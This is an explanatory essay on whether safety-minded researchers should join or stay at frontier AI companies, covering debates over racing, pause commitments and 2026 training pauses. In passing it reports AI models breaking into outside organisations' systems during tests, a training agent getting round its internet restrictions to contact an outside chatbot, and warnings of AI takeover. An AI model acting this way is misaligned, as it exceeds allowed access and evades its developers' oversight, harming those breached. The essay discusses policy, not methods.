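Mowshowitz also objected on moral grounds. Alexander had compared working at an AI company with using its products, which also helps the company a little. Mowshowitz was appalled by the comparison and said it was just the argument that if you don't do the evil thing, someone else will. He said he was not a *deontologist*, someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their consequences, but that racing to superintelligence under these conditions looked wrong by that standard. He allowed that a person might sometimes have to do it anyway.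 But he demanded that people have a very good reason to build something that might kill everyone, and that they not pretend that building it is innocent.

Mowshowitz was less sure than Alexander's most pessimistic critics that alignment would fail. He thought developers might get by with a series of temporary methods until AI systems could do the alignment research for them, but he doubted that companies were competent enough to do this. Even if they succeeded, he said, nobody had a good plan for what to do with an obedient superintelligence. A safety researcher who stays may therefore solve alignment and still see the project end badly.

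### Who are the good guys?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to the kind of rule that Plan C follows. As Buterin (2026) describes the plan in *Contra Scott on SURA*, companies that take alignment seriously race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. They then put all their effort into making one system safe and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

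Buterin compared this plan with an American entrepreneur's openly domineering call to win the race. He found Alexander's tone far wiser but thought the two plans amounted to the same argument: AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should accelerate. He disputed the premise that people can safely act on their own belief that they are the good side. He asked whether the world would be better if everyone behaved that way. He also used against Alexander an old essay in which Alexander had recommended *asymmetric weapons*, such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, over violence, which works equally well for everyone. A lead in AI is more like violence, because it helps whoever has it.

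The objection is strong because nearly all the leading companies say they are the responsible ones. They may not be equally responsible, and a person may have good evidence about which company is better. But the second step of Plan C requires the companies to recognise the critical moment and stop just when they have the most to gain from continuing. If Irving is right that companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, this step is likely to fail. In his answer to Buterin, Alexander accepted that it might fail.

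That answer, which Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes at length, repeated that Alexander's second choice after a global pause was a pause among the careful companies. He said he had never suggested that people who fail to get a fair bargain should press the better side to surrender. He offered four comparisons:

- He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and would not tell good citizens to stop voting for them.
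- He thinks war is evil but would not ask Ukraine to surrender, or good people to desert its army.
- He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons together, but would not want one to disarm while its enemies kept theirs.
- He dislikes Twitter but would not ask honest people to leave it to the dishonest.

Ben Pace replied with comparisons of his own. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a group of citizens raises a militia to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asked whether a government that had defeated the cartels should reward the militia or arrest it too. In another, one country secretly builds enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction, and another country starts doing the same to get there first. In the most direct comparison, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday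 device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's, and an employee has to decide whether to stay or to quit and condemn both companies.

The dispute is over whether the danger comes from who wins or from what both sides are building. Ukraine's victory would not threaten Ukrainians with the same fate as its defeat, but a careful company that builds a superintelligence it cannot control could kill everyone, as a careless one could. Unlike Ukraine, which did not choose its war, Anthropic's founders chose to enter the race. Pace's comparisons are closer to AI on both points.

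Alexander's analogies are closer to the situation of AI companies in another respect. In Pace's analogy, the government has already stopped the cartels and only has to decide what to do about the militia. Nobody has stopped the other AI companies, and an employee cannot arrest them. Pace's story about the doomsday company avoids this difficulty, but it doesn't address how much safer the world is if the more upstanding company gets there first, and Alexander's case depends on that.

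### What the companies promised

On 21 March 2026, before the argument about SURA, protesters asked the leading companies to commit to a mutual pause, in which each would stop AI research if every other company in the world agreed to. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Alexander thought the request was reasonable but very unlikely to succeed. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already informally agreed to something similar in principle, and that Anthropic had expressed interest without committing.

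A month earlier, Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause development on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safety conditions for the company's work. Under the version that took effect on 24 February, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This follows the logic of Plan C, in which a lead gives a careful company time for safety. But no company has a significant lead in a close race, so the policy may never require a pause when one is most needed.

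That spring, Alexander was annoyed that opponents of a pause misunderstood what its supporters wanted. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is an invented dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a verified agreement between America and China, and an opponent keeps answering that America cannot stop alone. By the autumn, though, some people were asking companies to stop alone, and Irving accused Alexander of misrepresenting them.

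Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the February policy. Business Standard reports that he saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, because models then could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He now thought an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment, security and testing. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies to check whether the companies kept their commitments. He also wanted democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits, then cooperate with authoritarian governments as far as anyone could verify compliance.

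Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis called Dario Amodei's approach the right path and linked it to his own proposal for an industry body that could test models and eventually coordinate a slowdown. All three endorsed slowing down together, but neither they nor Amodei promised to stop if the others did not.

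David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, pointed out that companies that want to slow down can do so without anyone's approval, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. Each company can indeed slow down on its own, but Amodei argued that an agreement among competitors to do so could count as illegal collusion and would require at least a waiver from competition law. Sacks also suspected the companies of wanting the state to protect them from competition. Aidan Gomez, who founded the smaller AI company Cohere, asked whether a few dominant firms should set safety standards for everyone. An agreement could serve the companies' commercial interests and still reduce the danger, which is a good reason for people outside the companies to write its terms.

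An agreement among American companies would also leave out China, which had rejected calls to slow down, according to Financial Express' *AI’s safety reckoning* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that Amodei published a second essay around the start of December, with five proposals for legislation and an account of steps Anthropic had taken alone. OpenAI suggested measuring the pace of progress by its models' *perplexity*, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Companies that agree to limit their pace need a way to measure it, but perplexity after pretraining would miss whatever a model gains from later training.

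### Did rivals slow down when a company paused?

Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some work in 2026. OpenAI said on 18 August that, for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, it had paused *reinforcement learning* for models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for successful actions. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of outside organisations during tests. The company said on 31 August that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

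OpenAI stopped more work in late September. On 20 September an agent in a training run got round restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had better safeguards. It also reportedly shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

OpenAI's rivals did not stop in response. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's incident. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Google released two models called Hydrogen and Neon, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #195* that the new Astra matched Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and trailed it by three points on another index. So OpenAI was still level or nearly level with its closest rival a few weeks after its broadest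 pause.

The evidence is too weak to show that a company can pause without losing much ground or that its rivals will ignore the pause. Most of the training for a model released in November may have happened before the September pause, so any lost ground might not appear until later releases. The pauses were also short, since two weeks is less than 4 per cent of the year or two that Amodei wanted.

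These pauses also did not test Irving's plan. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped particular kinds of work because their own systems had misbehaved. They did not stop all capabilities research, invite rivals to join them, or say they would resume if nobody did. A rival reading the announcements would have had no reason to think that pausing its own work would make the others pause for longer. A test would need a public offer, a broad pause and enough time for others to respond.

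### Capabilities jobs and safety jobs

A capabilities researcher who shares Coxon's fears has a weak case for staying. The argument that the company would easily replace her is at most an excuse. Plan C gives her a real reason, because under it her work widens a careful company's lead. But she would have to believe that her company will stop and use its lead for safety when the time comes, and that her work isn't simply pushing its rivals to go faster. The close results in November make a long lead look unlikely. She doesn't have even this reason if she thinks her company is no more careful than the others.

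Coxon worked on pretraining, although the Hindustan Times article describes him as having worked on safety. His departure left one fewer person doing pretraining. If he had been a safety researcher, leaving would have taken someone away from the search for a plan, which Hubinger says does not exist.

A worried safety researcher is more likely to do good by staying. If she leaves, her successor may be less worried, or less willing to report bad results. AI systems may also take longer to replace her than to replace her colleagues in capabilities research. Mowshowitz's *AI #194* notes a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. But working on safety doesn't guarantee that she does good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as safety research and helped make ChatGPT a product. Her presence may also reassure recruits and regulators that the company has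 the danger under control. She should therefore ask whether the company has ever delayed or changed something because of work like hers, and whether she would be free to say so if it stopped listening.

Published advice differs on how much the type of job matters. In its guidance on working at frontier AI companies, the careers charity 80,000 Hours has treated some safety, security and policy jobs as promising for people who suit them, and has urged much more caution about jobs that mainly advance capabilities. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, rejects this distinction. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she told Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, and she called the philosopher Joe Carlsmith a sellout for joining. She is right if safety researchers mainly improve the company's reputation, but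 if they find dangers that the company then fixes, her rule would remove the people most likely to object.

Joining is also a different decision from staying. An employee who leaves can tell the public what she has seen, as Coxon did, while someone who declines an offer has no inside knowledge and attracts no attention. But an applicant can judge the company before she has colleagues, a salary and shares to lose. Anthropic's first public sale of shares, in November, gave its employees a larger interest in the company's success. An applicant who intends to leave if the company becomes reckless should write down what would count as reckless before she starts, and show it to somebody who doesn't work there.

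Employees can also press for change without resigning. Coxon asked researchers at the AI companies to "call for different conditions", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, and suggested agreements between companies on pace or a temporary ban on some advances. Researchers who would be hard to replace could together ask for a conditional pause like Irving's and say publicly that they will leave if the company refuses. If the company believed them, they would have more influence before leaving than after.

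Researchers who stay to gain influence may not have long to use it. Mowshowitz reports in the same newsletter that Paul Christiano warned of a material risk of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. The warning followed a November report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on how fast AI was accelerating AI research. Mowshowitz thought many people had revised their forecasts too far and warned against treating them as certain. But a researcher who finds Christiano's warning plausible cannot justify years of capabilities work by the influence she hopes to have afterwards.
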